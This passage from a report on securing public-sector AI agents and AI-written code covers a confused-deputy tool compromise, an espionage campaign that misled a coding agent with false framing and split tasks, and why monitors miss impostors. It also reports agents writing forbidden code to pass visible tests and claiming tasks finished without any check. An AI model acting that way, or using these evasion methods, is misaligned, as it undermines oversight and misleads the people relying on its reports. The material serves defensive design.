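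A government could combine these methods by publishing a central list of public bodies and their keys, letting agents carry signed credentials, and issuing a signed list of withdrawn agents that anyone can download. With 5,000 withdrawn agents at 100 bytes each, the list would take up half a megabyte. Because recipients download the whole list, they don't reveal which agent they want to check, and they can keep using their copies if the central server fails. However, a recipient who downloads the list every hour may accept a withdrawn agent for up to an hour. For suspensions, the payment service could download the list every minute.

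Privacy objections to listing official agents are fairly weak, because public bodies owe the public an account of how they use their powers. To protect staff from harassment, the public entry can name the office and the post and leave the owner's name in the internal registry. It should also omit the model version and the list of tools, which would help an attacker write hidden instructions for that agent.

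The objections are much stronger for agents that belong to members of the public. If a tenant's AI assistant had one permanent number that led to the tenant's name, the government could link the tenant's dealings with the housing office, the clinic and the tax office. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate contexts. The housing office only needs to know that the tenant has authorised the assistant to deal with a particular claim, and a credential limited to that claim can prove this without a number that other offices would recognise.

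## Detecting when someone else controls the agent

When HB-07 signs a request to suspend a payment, the payment service can verify the signature and check that HB-07 has permission to make the request, but it can't tell whose purpose the suspension serves. A thief may have copied the key, a document may have misled the agent, an employee with a valid login may have given it a dishonest task, or the Provider may have changed the model. The signature is valid in all these cases, so the office needs other evidence to detect them.

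### A minor tool with a trusted agent's powers

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* as joint guidance. In one of its invented scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and sends carefully worded requests through it. The agent carries them out with its own permissions, changing contracts and approving payments without triggering an alert.

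Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program uses its powers for someone who doesn't have them. The attacker doesn't need the agent's key. The log correctly records that the procurement agent approved the payment, so the entry looks like all the others and the attack takes longer to discover. For each stage of the scenario, the table lists checks, most of them from the guidance.

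| Stage | Check that could catch it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation grants broad access and never reviews it | Minimum permissions, reviewed regularly | Misuse of permissions the agent does need |
| Other agents trust the agent's outputs | Confirmation of important facts at their source | An error in the source |
| An attacker takes over a minor tool | A list of approved tools and versions, verified regularly | A harmful version that the tool's own supplier released |
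| The tool sends a request and the agent acts on it | Authorisation of each action, including who asked for it; comparison with the task | A harmful request that fits the task |
| The agent changes a contract or approves a payment | Approval by a person who consults another source | A person who approves without looking |
| The log shows a trusted agent at work | Comparison with records from other systems | False records that agree with each other |

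Suppose HB-07 uses a tool to look up addresses, and an attacker inserts a request to change a landlord's bank details into the tool's reply. The single-use tokens described earlier would block the change, because HB-07 has no permission to make it. But the attacker could instead insert a false statement that the tenant has moved out. HB-07 might then propose a suspension, which it has permission to do, and only checking whether the tenant had really moved out would reveal the problem.

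### A coding agent misled about its purpose

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a September 2025 campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

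The attackers told the agent that it was working for a legitimate security firm and testing defences. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work. People intervened mainly at a few decision points, such as approving the use of stolen passwords. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign, and it banned the accounts it identified over the next ten days.

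This is Anthropic's account of the misuse of its own product, and it doesn't name the targets. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, and it sells AI, which it recommends for defence. The account also includes details that make the agent look less capable, such as its tendency to invent passwords that didn't work.

This group controlled the agent as a user, whereas the attacker in the procurement scenario took over somebody else's agent. But the group had no right to enter the targets' systems, and the only evidence of permission was a claim in a prompt. Authority over an agent is separate from authority for what the agent does. The housing office should therefore give no weight to a prompt stating that the head of claims review has authorised a check of 40 tenants. HB-07's software should require a signed authorisation that it can verify outside the conversation.

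The case also shows a limit of human approval. The people who approved the main steps of the campaign were the attackers themselves. Approval protects an office only if the approver is independent of whoever set the task.

Poole (2026), a deputy chief executive at Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, discussed both the procurement scenario and Anthropic's case in a speech to audit committee chairs. Poole warned that a log may show only a trusted identity acting within its permissions. A reviewer who suspects that someone else controls the agent has to examine the sequence of actions and its effects, since each entry will look normal by itself.

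### Authorising each action

Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer-support agent keeps relying on stored permissions after an attacker takes over its scheduling component, and the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. If a central service decides whether to allow each action as it comes up, as in Shaw's system, a withdrawn permission stops working at the next action. At Shaw's median of 28 milliseconds per decision, 40 checks would add about 1.1 seconds to HB-07's morning's work.

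A fresh check stops a confused deputy only if it also covers who made the request. The service should allow an action only if the agent may take it and the requester may ask for it. HB-07 may propose suspensions, but the address tool may only supply addresses, so the service should refuse a suspension that the tool requests. In the guidance's example of a system without this rule, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions cover both.

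It is often hard to tell who asked for an action, because a model reads the officer's instructions and the tool's reply as one stream of text. The software around the model can instead track whether any outside text has entered a session and, once it has, require approval for every action that might harm someone. HB-07 can't review a claim without reading the tenant's papers, so almost every suspension would need approval under this rule. An agent that only compiles statistics from the office's own records could work with fewer interruptions.

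### Comparing an action with the task

The office can also list in advance the steps a task may involve. For "review claim 4471", these might be reading the file, querying this year's tax data, asking the tenant for an explanation and proposing a suspension. If HB-07 tries to look up the tenant's neighbours, the software stops it and alerts an officer. Such a list suits narrow tasks, but it can't distinguish a justified suspension from one based on a false remark, because proposing a suspension is allowed in both cases.

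A second AI model can assess actions that no list covers, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends using a secondary agent to check new tasks against policy. But text that misleads HB-07 may also mislead the second model. The office could show the second model only the original task and the proposed action, which would keep out the misleading text but also facts the model may need.

Neither method works well when applied to one action at a time, as the espionage case showed. To detect a former contractor steering HB-07 towards one landlord's tenants, the software would have to compare the whole series of reviews with the list of claims the office meant to review. The office would also have to choose that list by a method the contractor can't influence.

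### Unusual behaviour and false alarms

Monitoring software can learn an agent's usual behaviour, such as how many tax queries it makes per claim and at what hours, and raise an alarm when that behaviour changes. But hostile actions are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

As reported earlier, the KYA package detected 89% of simulated attacks, and Aegis raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless calls. Suppose one detector matched both figures, and 10 of an office's 10,000 daily actions were hostile. The detector would catch about nine of them and raise about 120 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. Investigating the alarms at five minutes each would take almost 11 hours a day. If the office applied the detector only to its 48 daily suspensions, it would get fewer than one false alarm a day but would miss an intruder who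 only reads tenants' files.

The detection figure comes from simulated attacks, and a real attacker who knows the agent's usual pattern can stay within it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss an impostor using a trusted identity until a confirmed anomaly appears. The espionage campaign was conspicuous because the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. Someone who redirected one rent payment a week would be much harder to detect. If the interference began before the software learned the usual pattern, the software would treat it as normal.

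### Separate approval for payments

For payments, the office can rely less on detecting bad intent and more on ensuring that a compromised agent cannot make a fraudulent payment on its own. An officer outside the agent's workflow approves each new payee or change of bank details. The approval screen shows the name, amount and account number from the payment system, not from the agent's summary. The officer confirms a changed account by calling a number already on file. An attacker would then have to control the agent and deceive the officer through a different channel.

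The guidance adds that system designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this choice could exempt its own actions. The office should also apply the rule to the total paid to each account. Otherwise a misled agent could split a payment of 9,000 into ten payments of 900, each below a limit of 1,000.

Suspensions need a different safeguard, because no money reaches the attacker and no account number looks wrong. The officer has to confirm the stated reason for the suspension, for example by asking the tenant whether they have moved out.

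### Which model and software are running

These checks concern the agent's actions. An office may also want to know whether the model it is using now is the one it tested and approved. How well it can tell depends mainly on whether it can inspect the model file or can only use the model through a remote service.

If the office has the model file, its software can verify the Provider's digital signature before loading it. A valid signature proves that the file is the one the Provider signed, but not that the model is safe, because a Provider can sign a model that already contains a backdoor. It also doesn't cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model, which can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model would. The office has to fingerprint those separately.

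Attestation extends the check to a running system. A special processor isolates part of its memory and computes fingerprints of the software as it loads, and of the model file if configured to do so. As in the tax office's check of HB-07, the office's system sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the fingerprints, using a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The office verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with its approved list. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents use attestation to prove they are running expected, unmodified code.

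An attested agent can still be under someone else's influence. In the procurement scenario the agent's own software is unchanged, and in the espionage case the attackers misled Claude Code through prompts, so attesting the agent would not have detected the problem in either. Attestation could reveal the altered tool, but only if the tool also ran on suitable hardware. The office must also trust the processor's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated the TEE.fail attack, which extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access, which the company hosting the model has but an outsider normally doesn't.

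When a Provider offers neither the file nor attestation, the office can send the model the same prompts at intervals and check whether the distribution of answers has changed. Suppose that at purchase HB-07's model recommended suspension in 90 of 100 runs of an invented borderline claim, and now it does so in 75. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. But an office that tested 50 such claims every week with a 1% threshold would get a false alarm about every two weeks, so it should repeat a test before it accuses anyone.

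Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a more powerful test that compares the full text of the answers. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected a range of modifications with a median success rate of 77.4%. They tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 had a different distribution from those of the models Meta had released. The test doesn't show the cause, which could be that a service compressed the model to save money or that its software contains a fault.

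Meta publishes its Llama models, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. With an unpublished model, the office can compare today's answers only with earlier ones from the same service. This reveals a change but can't show that the model was ever the one in the contract. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the right model, so the prompts should look like real claims and arrive at irregular times. If a change affects only one rare input, the test will miss it unless it includes that input.

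### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A Provider may influence an agent openly, through contract terms and the model's training. In 2026, two courts examined this kind of control in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it considered the model unsafe for those uses. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop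 using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

The department argued that it could not depend on a model whose maker might interfere. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception, and that an executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company didn't object to that use.

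Anthropic answered that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it runs on the department's systems, and can't see the prompts. A deployed model changes only when somebody installs a new one, and the department and its cloud companies test each new model before they approve it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically.

On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost all claims. The government had not rebutted the evidence about access and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its records contained no explanation of why its own tests would fail to find hidden biases. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

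On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. It pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The majority found no retaliation, because the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

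The rulings differ partly because they apply different statutes. The California statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the D.C. Circuit statute covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion through deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that a supplier can now be treated as a security risk for openly enforcing its licence terms.

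The courts also emphasised different moments of control. The California ruling relied on evidence that Anthropic can't reach a model after delivery, while the D.C. Circuit stressed the restrictions that Anthropic builds in beforehand. The law firm Jones Walker reports that the D.C. Circuit also asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Both findings can be true, and a public body has to consider both. But built-in limits and unpredictability are common to AI models. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reason for caution about every supplier, so it explains little about why the department excluded Anthropic.

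On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal.

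### Hosted models and models a government runs itself

Who can alter a model after purchase depends on who runs it. The table compares a Provider's ordinary online service, a Provider's model installed in a government-controlled environment, and a published model file that a government downloads and runs.

| | Provider's online service | Provider's model in a government environment | Published model run by the government |
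|---|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the model | The Provider, possibly without notice | The government or its contractor, after testing | The government |
| Who can see prompts | Potentially the Provider | The government and its contractors | The government |
| How to verify the model | Tests of its answers, or attestation if offered | Attestation or a signed file | A signed file, and attestation if the hardware supports it |
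| Who can notice misuse | The Provider and the office | Mainly the government | The government |
| Who set the trained-in limits | The Provider | The Provider, perhaps with special terms | The original developer, though the government can retrain the model |

Restrictions in an online service can disrupt public work even if nobody intends sabotage. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The California court found no sign of malice or negligence. The city could face a similar problem if a safety filter blocked letters that describe domestic violence. HB-07 would then fail to process claims from the tenants who most need a quick decision.

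An environment that the Provider can't reach removes the risk of silent replacement, but it also removes the protection of the Provider's monitoring. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because it monitored activity on its own service. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the monitoring safeguard can't stop the model. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. A government that chooses this arrangement has to read those scores itself and employ people who know how to respond to them.

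Whoever runs a model must also keep it up to date. A fixed version helps the housing office with appeals because a reviewer can rerun an old case on the same model. But its known weaknesses remain until the office tests and installs a replacement. A single city may lack the staff for this work, though a national agency could run one environment for many cities.

Because an officer still approves each suspension, an online service could be acceptable for HB-07 if the Provider keeps the version fixed, announces changes and lets the office test them first. The case for a government-run model is stronger if the agent handles especially sensitive files or acts without approval. The city's own administrators could replace a government-run model, so the attestation results should also go to an auditor outside the department that runs it.

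## Checking code written by AI

Attestation can confirm which model wrote the city's payslip program, but an approved model can still write a bad program. The office needs to know whether the program does what the office asked, whether an attacker could misuse it, and whether the program on the server is the one the reviewer read. Each point needs its own evidence, because a program can convert every wage correctly and still let a forged payslip run commands on the tax database. If somebody replaces the program after the review, the review doesn't cover the replacement.

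### How much government code AI writes

Published government figures mostly cover tools and time saved, not the share of code that AI writes. The Government Digital Service (GDS) offered 2,500 licences for coding assistants to British central government organisations between November 2024 and February 2025. GDS's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) reports that users of one assistant, GitHub Copilot, accepted 15.8% of the lines it suggested, and that 39% of users said they had committed suggested code, meaning they had saved it to a project's stored code. Neither figure measures how much government software AI wrote. The trial also tested assistants that suggest lines to a person, whereas a coding agent can change many files and run programs before anyone checks its work.

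Several governments have since widened access. In *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026), the British government offered public bodies licences of up to six months for tools including Copilot and Claude. MeriTalk (2026) reported that, at a conference in June, an official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said the department's technology staff save about eight hours a week on software development. The US tax agency has used AI to rewrite code in a 60-year-old programming language, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). Singapore seems to be at an earlier stage. GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* describes most public agencies there as still experimenting with assistants.

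Suppliers give higher figures. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code (TechSpot, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*). DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* reports an average of about 30% of merged code across more than 500 organisations in early 2026, based on developers' own estimates. Public bodies buy software from companies like these, so even one that has never used a coding agent probably runs some AI-written code.

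### One change on its way into service

Suppose HB-07 changes the payslip program to accept weekly wages. The program should multiply the weekly wage by 52 and divide by 12 to get a monthly figure, but HB-07 writes code that multiplies it by four. A tenant who earns 450 a week has a monthly income of 1,950, which is above the limit of 1,900. The program calculates 1,800, so the office keeps paying and may later demand the money back.

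The change has four other faults. It copies employers' names from payslips straight into a database query, contains the access token for the tax database, adds an outside PDF-reading package with a known flaw, and skips the income check for one bank account. The table shows how the office's gates (the checks a change must pass before it enters service) would deal with them.

| Gate | What it could catch | What it could miss |
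|---|---|---|
| Human review | The exception for one bank account, if the reviewer asks why it is there | Faults in code that looks normal, such as multiplying by four |
| Automated tests | The wrong conversion, if a test uses a wage near the limit | Anything no test tries, such as that one bank account |
| Static analysis (inspecting code without running it) | Employers' names that reach the database unchecked | The wrong conversion, which is valid arithmetic |
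| Secret scanning | The access token | A secret in an unfamiliar format |
| Dependency scanning | The known flaw in the PDF package | A flaw that nobody has reported |
| Signed build | A program that did not come from the office's build service | Faults in the source code that the reviewer approved |
| Deployment in stages | Odd results when the program runs on past claims without changing payments | Situations that the past claims don't contain |

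Human review is the first check on code written by AI, but it is less reliable than its place in most rules suggests. Sandelin (2026), in *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?*, cites a study in which 30 professional developers reviewed a web application with seven known flaws. They found 33% of the flaws on average, and one developer in five found none. Sandelin also reports that telling reviewers to focus on security improved detection eightfold. That multiple can't apply to the 33% average, because the result would exceed 100%, but the instruction is easy to give.

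*Security*, by Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), requires a second reviewer for security-critical code. If each reviewer independently found 33% of the flaws, two would find about 55%. The real gain is probably smaller, because both are likely to miss the same hard-to-find flaws.

Tests can fail to expose the wrong conversion. Multiplying by four gives a different verdict from the correct formula only for weekly wages between about 438 and 475, so tests with wages of 300 and 600 would miss the error. Engineers often measure test coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, but a single test with a wage of 300 counts the faulty line as covered. If HB-07 also writes the tests, it may repeat its mistake and expect 1,800 for a wage of 450. An officer should therefore use the benefit rules to work out the expected results for some tests. The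 office should hide some of these tests from the agent, since Vaid's experiments showed that agents may write forbidden code to pass a test they can see.

Static analysis follows the paths that data can take through a program and reports dangerous ones, such as a path that carries text from a stranger's document into a database command. Defra requires AI-written code to pass SonarQube, a static analysis tool, before it joins the main codebase. But if most of a tool's findings are probably false alarms, as with the scanner Agent Audit, staff may start to dismiss the true ones too.

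Secret scanners look for strings that resemble passwords or tokens. They should cover the agent's logs as well as its code. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) found 1,326 records with credential-like strings in the logs of 45 coding-agent sessions, including five distinct tokens that matched known formats. The office has to revoke a leaked token, because deleting it from the latest version of the code still leaves it in earlier versions in the project's history. Defra also tells teams to block coding assistants from reading files that contain secrets.

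A dependency scanner compares the packages in a program with a database of known flaws. Models sometimes invent a package name, and an attacker can then publish a harmful package under that name. The scanner may miss this package if nobody has reported it yet. An office can avoid this by restricting its build service to packages on an approved list. The Home Office's compliance checklist, *SEGAS 00020*, asks teams whether they understand and manage the risk of dependencies that AI introduces.

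Once the change has passed these gates, a build service turns the approved source code into a program and signs it. The server accepts only programs with that signature, and HB-07 must not have access to the signing key. Defra wants a person to approve any action by the model that writes to a database, runs a command or merges code. Coding agents constantly run commands to test their work, so applying this rule literally would produce hundreds of requests that people approve without looking. An office could let the agent run commands freely on an isolated machine with invented claims, and require approval for anything it does outside that machine.

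### Measurements from 2024 and 2026

The best-known figure on the security of AI-written code is now out of date. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) gave five models 67 prompts for short C programs. They checked the programs with ESBMC, a tool that searches for any input that would make a program violate a safety property, for example by reading beyond the end of its memory. ESBMC found bugs in about 48% of the programs, and about 30% passed. The rest did not compile or gave no clear result.

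Ji and colleagues tested the models in early 2024 with prompts from a collection designed to provoke common weaknesses, and they describe their result as a rough upper bound. Three of the five models were small, with seven billion parameters, and none worked as an agent that could test and revise its code. Many of the bugs were memory errors, which are rare in programs written in languages such as Python. Fu and colleagues (2024), whom Ji and colleagues cite, examined Copilot's code in real public projects and found weaknesses in 32.8% of Python samples and 24.5% of JavaScript samples.

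Newer studies look at how agents work and what happens to their code in review. Khan and K S, who work at Intel, divided their 45 sessions into episodes, each running from one human instruction to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes. The researchers' software searched these for any check after the last edit, such as compiling the code, running a test or opening the changed web page. It found none in 224 of them (25.1%).

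Khan checked the software's labels by inspecting a random sample of 30 episodes for each. "Unverified" was correct in 25 of the 30, and "verified" in 29. After correcting for both kinds of error, an estimated 23.4% of code-changing episodes ended without a check (0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033; 95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 tasks that agents marked as complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the claim of completion.

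Khan and K S present the study as a pilot because all the sessions came from Khan's own computer and one product, Copilot's agent mode, and much of the work concerned tools for testing chips. Their software could not detect tests that a person ran by hand, which makes the gap look larger, but it also counted failed checks, which makes the gap look smaller. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks, and most of the others consisted of running the changed program or looking at its screen. Khan and K S also cite a separate analysis of benchmark runs, which found repeated errors, blind retries or missing verification in 10.7% of the runs that had passed.

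A housing office can't assume that its rate is one in four, but it can calculate the rate from its logs. It can also have the merge service reject any change edited after its last successful test.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers 300 million work events at 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision and reviewers wrote more comments. The code may have been worse, or the changes may have been larger and harder to follow. Either way, a public body that buys coding agents without adding reviewers is likely to end up with a backlog of reviews, or with people approving changes they haven't read.

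Sandelin also cites a September 2025 analysis of one very large company, where teams with AI assistants produced code four times as fast and had ten times as many security findings, or about 2.5 times as many per unit of output. One company's results can't establish a general rate, and a finding is not always a real flaw.

These later results measure different things from the 48% figure, so none of them updates it. The Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, reports in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence. An office can still test its own gates by planting known flaws in trial changes and counting how many get through.

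### From the reviewed source to the running program

A reviewer reads source code, but the server runs a package built from it, and an attacker can tamper with the build. In 2020, intruders altered the build process at SolarWinds, an American software company. The company then signed and shipped an update containing a backdoor that its developers had not written, and several US government agencies installed it. Reviewing the stored source code would not have revealed the backdoor, nor would checking the signature, which was genuine.

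A signed build record links the package to its source. The build service lists the version of the source code, the build instructions, the packages it used and the fingerprint of the result, and signs the list. Two open projects, SLSA and in-toto, define formats and rules for such records. Suppose the program on the city's server has the fingerprint 9e41. The record for 9e41 lists source version a7c2, and the reviewer's approval is also for a7c2, so the program can be traced to the approved source. If the record listed a7d0, the source would have changed after the approval.

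The office still depends on an honest build service. A reproducible build removes much of that dependence. Engineers set up the process so that the same source code and tools always produce a bit-for-bit identical package. A second organisation can then build the program itself and compare fingerprints. To tamper with the package undetected, an intruder would have to corrupt both builders in the same way. The main work is removing small differences between builds, such as the timestamps that many tools write into the package. Reproducible builds can't reveal a backdoor in the source code, because both builders would include it.

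The same method cannot verify the step before the build, because HB-07 may write different code when it receives the same instruction again. Computer Weekly reported that GDS guidance recommends never making source code or build processes depend on a model giving a specific response, unless the team tests extensively and accepts frequent breakage. The office should store the code the reviewer approved and build from it.

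A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components and their versions. When someone announces a flaw in version 2.3 of a PDF package, an office with 40 programs can search all 40 lists and find the affected programs within minutes. The list doesn't show whether a program ever uses the faulty part, and it will be incomplete if the tool that made it missed any components. It also doesn't record who or what wrote each component.

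Labels can supply that last fact for the office's own code. The *Generative AI Usage Policy* of UIS DevOps at the University of Cambridge requires staff to disclose AI use with an "Assisted-by" line in the note that accompanies each change. The housing office's labels would need more than the model's name. They could give the agent (HB-07, version 3), the run (5518), the instruction number and the reviewer. The instruction may contain a tenant's details, so it belongs in the protected log, with only its fingerprint in the label. If the Provider later reported a fault in version 3, the office could list every change that version had made.

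### Can anyone trace AI-written code?

Sandelin, who works on AI at a NATO agency but writes in a personal capacity, argues that a ban on AI-written code in defence procurement is unenforceable. Inspecting code can't reveal its origin, because a person and an AI can write the same function. Only the tool that generates the code can record its origin, as it generates it, and Sandelin argues that no party in the supply chain keeps such records or has a reason to. Open-source components already contain AI-written repairs. Developers under a ban use the tools anyway because employers reward fast work, and this hidden use leaves no log.

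A detector based on style would be of little use for enforcement, although AI-written code may have a recognisable style even if single functions don't. If the detector recognised 95% of AI-written functions and wrongly flagged 5% of human-written ones, then in a codebase of 1,000 functions, 100 of them AI-written, it would flag 95 correctly and 45 wrongly. About one accusation in three would be false, which is too many to justify a penalty, so Sandelin is right about inspection after the fact.

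The Home Office and Defra have taken steps to record AI use in code at the source, so the claim that nobody keeps such records is too broad. The Home Office's engineering standard, *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, requires teams to mark AI-assisted changes and make them visible and auditable through their normal processes. According to Defra's *Git AI*, the department is testing an open-source tool that tracks which parts of a codebase came from AI, though it does not yet recommend it. A public body can go further with its own agents. If HB-07 can submit changes only through its own account, and its software adds and signs the label, those changes are as traceable to it as its suspensions are.

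A signed label is good evidence that an agent submitted a change, but a missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the code, since an engineer can copy code from a chatbot on a private phone and submit it as their own. For bought software, the office depends on what the supplier recorded and is willing to share. Sandelin still recommends asking suppliers for their records, because even incomplete ones narrow the search after someone discovers that a model was compromised.

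A rule against AI-written code will fail, but a rule about which checks all code must pass can work because the office controls those checks. Defra and the Home Office both hold AI-written code to the same security standard as other code. British guidance also tells developers to understand and take responsibility for AI-written code as if they had written every line, according to *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. This makes a person answerable for the code but does not show that they understood it.

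### Proving one rule

A machine-checked proof covers every case within its assumptions, whereas tests cover only selected cases. Engineers first write the rule as a precise mathematical statement, called a specification. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program satisfies it. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each logical step, so the office has to trust the checker but not whoever wrote the proof.

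Take the rule that no payment is suspended without a stored approval. Let A be the set of claims with a stored approval and S the set of claims whose payments are suspended. The specification is S ⊆ A, which means that every suspended claim also has an approval. The program can do three things:

- *Approve* adds a claim to A.
- *Suspend* adds a claim to S if the claim is already in A, and otherwise does nothing.
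- *Restore* removes a claim from S.

S starts empty, so the rule holds at first. *Approve* only enlarges A and *Restore* only shrinks S, so neither can break the rule. *Suspend* can't break it either, because it adds to S only what is already in A. The rule therefore holds after any sequence of steps, however long, which no number of tests could establish.

Suppose an officer approves the suspension of claim 4471 in March and restores the payment in April. In June, HB-07 suspends it again without a new approval. Claim 4471 is still in A, so the program allows the suspension and the proof remains valid. The office intended every suspension to need its own approval, but the specification doesn't require that.

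A better specification counts the approvals (a) and suspensions (s) of each claim so far and requires s ≤ a at all times. *Suspend* then works only if s < a. In June both numbers are 1, so the program refuses the suspension.

Even the better rule has gaps. If HB-07 can call *Approve* itself, the program will meet the specification even if no officer decides anything. A program that never suspends payments also meets it, so the specification must cover what the program has to do as well as what it must not do. The proof doesn't cover other programs that write directly to the payment database. It may also assume that requests arrive one at a time, in which case two simultaneous requests could use the same approval.

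A wrong specification can make a whole project fail. Engineers could have proved that the Robodebt software divided annual earnings by 26 correctly, and the debts would still have been wrong, because the error was in the rule. If one agent writes the program, the specification and the proof, the checker confirms only that the three agree. An officer and a lawyer should therefore read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the program, and test it on histories it ought to forbid, such as the suspension in June.

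Such proofs used to take so much work that only a few critical systems had them. Researchers finished the main proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, in 2009 after roughly 20 person-years of work. ESBMC checks general safety properties automatically, but Ji and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers were highly unlikely to run all their code through such a tool because of the time and computing power it needs.

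By late 2026, AI had greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs, at least in mathematics. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes agents that took 24 days to produce a checked version of a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

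These projects don't show what it would cost to prove a benefits program correct. Mathematicians had already agreed on what the theorems state, whereas a benefits office has to turn a statute, with its exceptions and discretion, into exact rules. That work is still expensive and needs people who know the law. The housing office would do best to start with a few short rules about serious actions, such as the one on approvals, and use tests and review for the rest of the program.

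### More flaws than repairs

AI has made finding software flaws much faster, but people are not protected until someone repairs them. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects under Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic lists 37,966 candidate flaws on its public dashboard. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. If the same share held for all the candidates, almost 36,000 would be real, though the reviewed ones may not be typical.

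By November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project. Only about 4% of these 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed. The security firm VulnCheck made the count, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

An earlier count, quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), showed that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs as of 22 May. The two counts may use slightly different definitions. If they are comparable, reports rose by about 3,500 in under six months, while known repairs rose by only 120.

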